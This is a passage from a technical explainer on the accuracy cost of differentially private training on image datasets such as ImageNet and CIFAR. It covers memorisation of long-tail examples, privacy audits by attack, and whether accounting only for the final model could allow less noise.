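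Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, street-number photographs and news articles, but not ImageNet. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 25 epochs of shuffled training, with σ set at the floor.

| Batch size | σ | No clipping or noise | DP-SGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |

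The gap shrinks as the batch grows, even though σ rises. Some of it may come from tuning, since the optimiser settings were chosen for training without noise and then reused for the private runs.

ImageNet appears only in the calculations. With batches of 1,024 and σ at the floor, ε is at least 24.6 after one epoch and 268 after 25 epochs. So with small batches, noise at the floor can ruin accuracy while giving almost no privacy, but this doesn't prove that a gap must remain with large batches.

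### Learning from a single example

The argument from rare examples is more relevant to photographs. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of groups, such as birds of one species seen from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare (a "long tail"), so even a large dataset contains many groups with just one example.

A model that learns the label of a group's only training example can recognise others from the same group. Some of these examples are useless outliers, but the model can't tell which because it has seen only one member of each group, so its best strategy is to learn them all.

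Feldman measures memorisation of an example as the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. The difference is large when a model can't infer the label from the rest of the data.

In one calculation, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 groups, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a method that fails to fit those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

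Differential privacy directly limits this kind of learning, because removing a photograph from the training set can change the probability that the model labels it correctly by only so much. Feldman's simplest bound on memorisation is e^ε − 1 + δ. This exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.7, so it places no limit on memorisation at ε = 8.

The detection rates that Gomez and colleagues calculated for Gaussian noise imply a limit on how much training on a photograph can improve a model's accuracy on it. If a model would label the photograph correctly 1% of the time without training on it, training on it can raise this to at most about 20% at ε = 8 and 1.9% at ε = 1. If the model would be right 10% of the time, as with guessing among ten classes, the limits are about 60% and 15%. So a model can still memorise a fair amount at ε = 8, but very little at ε = 1.

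The limit at ε = 8 is close to a case that Feldman worked out, in which memorisation can't exceed one half. With 5,000 groups and ten classes, that cap lowers accuracy by 3.5 points when there are 10,000 examples and by 1.5 points when there are 50,000. The drop is smaller with more data because fewer groups are left with a single example. In a mixed population, the drop can be more than twice as large for a smaller subgroup.

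### What rare examples are worth on ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation on ImageNet by training 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They used random subsets because leaving out one image at a time would have taken far too many training runs.

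About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Memorised images are therefore more useful than average, but removing nearly a third of the dataset lowered accuracy only slightly in both cases.

They also looked for test images that depended on a particular training image, meaning that including that image in training raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,462 such test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on only one training image. The strongest links were mostly between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

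Given these figures, rare examples are unlikely to explain most of a 36-point gap. If the privately trained model misclassified all 1,462 of those test images, accuracy would fall by less than three points. At ε = 8 it needn't misclassify them all, since some memorisation is still possible.

The true loss could be somewhat higher than 3.4 points, because a network retrained without the memorised images may memorise others. Privacy also restricts learning from small groups. With Gaussian noise, about six similar photographs at ε = 1 can together have as much influence as one photograph at ε = 8, so the network would miss more of the long tail under a strict privacy budget.

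*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, the removal experiment would already include any such gain on ImageNet's own test images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical need for memorisation applies to typical datasets.

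Another of Feldman and Zhang's experiments may help explain why private fine-tuning works so well. When they trained full networks on CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. When they retrained only the last layer, using features from a network trained on all the data, the number fell to 38 and accuracy stayed at about 76%. Most memorisation seems to happen while a network learns its features, so training only the last layer privately prevents little of it.

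### Counting only the final model

The gap might be smaller than current accounting implies. Standard accounting assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, but an organisation that trains on its own computers can keep those secret. If the final model alone reveals less, existing runs are more private than their published ε, and new runs could use less noise.

The noise added in later updates can hide a photograph's earlier effect on the weights. If two training runs make the same random choices but one dataset contains an extra photograph, that photograph pushes their weights apart, and each later update blurs the difference with fresh noise. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the updates also pull the weights back together. The privacy loss then levels off instead of growing with every step.

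*Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) extended this analysis to training in batches and found it most useful for tasks that converge slowly or moderately. But the assumptions remain restrictive. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (October 2026) compares two main approaches, one requiring updates that never move runs further apart and the other requiring strong convexity. Its own analysis covers generalised linear models, which are much simpler than deep networks.

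In a deep network, an update can push two runs further apart. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gave the first privacy bound that levels off without assuming convexity. In *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, Chien and Li (2024) point out that with full batches, this bound is no better than the guarantee from adding enough noise at the end to cover the whole region of allowed weights. They proved a tighter bound, which requires that region to be bounded and the gradients to change gradually with the weights.

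The size of the bound depends on how fast the runs can separate. For smooth losses, one update can multiply the distance between them by up to c = 1 + λβ, where λ is the learning rate and β limits how quickly the gradient changes. Noise added k updates later then counts 1/c²ᵏ as much. If c is 1, as it is for convex losses, later noise counts in full and keeps accumulating, but if c is 1.1, all later noise together counts for less than five updates of noise at full weight.

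The record ImageNet run shows how little the theorem might help. With a learning rate of 32, each update added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0024 to every weight. Over five updates, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 0.005. If the two runs could drift even a distance of 1 apart, that would be nearly 200 standard deviations, and the privacy loss would level off far above any useful ε. The theorem also doesn't cover this run, which didn't confine its weights to a bounded region.

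Chien and Li acknowledge several of these limits. Treating all the weights as one vector makes the constants large for neural networks, clipping complicates the assumptions about gradients, and the bound is no better than standard accounting until training has run for some time. Their neural-network example has only two layers.

No general theorem can avoid such assumptions. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks exactly as much as all the intermediate models together. At each step, the gradient of this loss computes the evidence that the target was in the batch and adds it to a running total stored in the weights. Nobody would train an image classifier with this loss, so the counterexample doesn't show that ordinary networks leak as much.

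Researchers have also attacked real private models to measure how much they leak. In Annamalai's review of this work, the leakage measured by attacks on the final model was usually below the proven ε, but came close to it when training didn't sample random batches. ImageNet runs do sample random batches, so their final models may leak less than the accounting allows.

However, weak attacks are poor evidence of privacy. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues added a filter that removes suspicious examples during training. The measured ε dropped to about zero while the proven ε stayed the same. They conclude that either the filtered models are more private or researchers need better attacks.

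### What a better analysis could gain

Linear losses, whose gradients don't depend on the weights, give a rough idea of what final-model accounting could achieve. Annamalai cites a result by Choquette-Choo and colleagues that, in this case, the final model reveals only a noisy count of how many times training used an example, where the noise has variance Sσ².

In the ImageNet run with batches of 16,384, each photograph is used about 920 times and the noise has a standard deviation of 671. The ratio of these two numbers is 1.37, which is η times √2, so ε is almost the same as under standard accounting. Hiding the intermediate models gains very little here because σ is already above the privacy wall. For a larger gain, the influence of early examples on the network would have to fade during training, as it does in strongly convex models.

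Smaller batches would benefit much more. With batches of 1,024 and the same effective noise, σ is only 0.16, and standard accounting gives almost no privacy. In the linear case, however, ε would stay close to 8. Nobody has proved that deep networks behave the same way. If they did, private ImageNet runs could use these smaller batches, which have done better at equal noise. At about 1.4 points for each halving of the batch size, that would recover five or six points and cut the computation sixteenfold.
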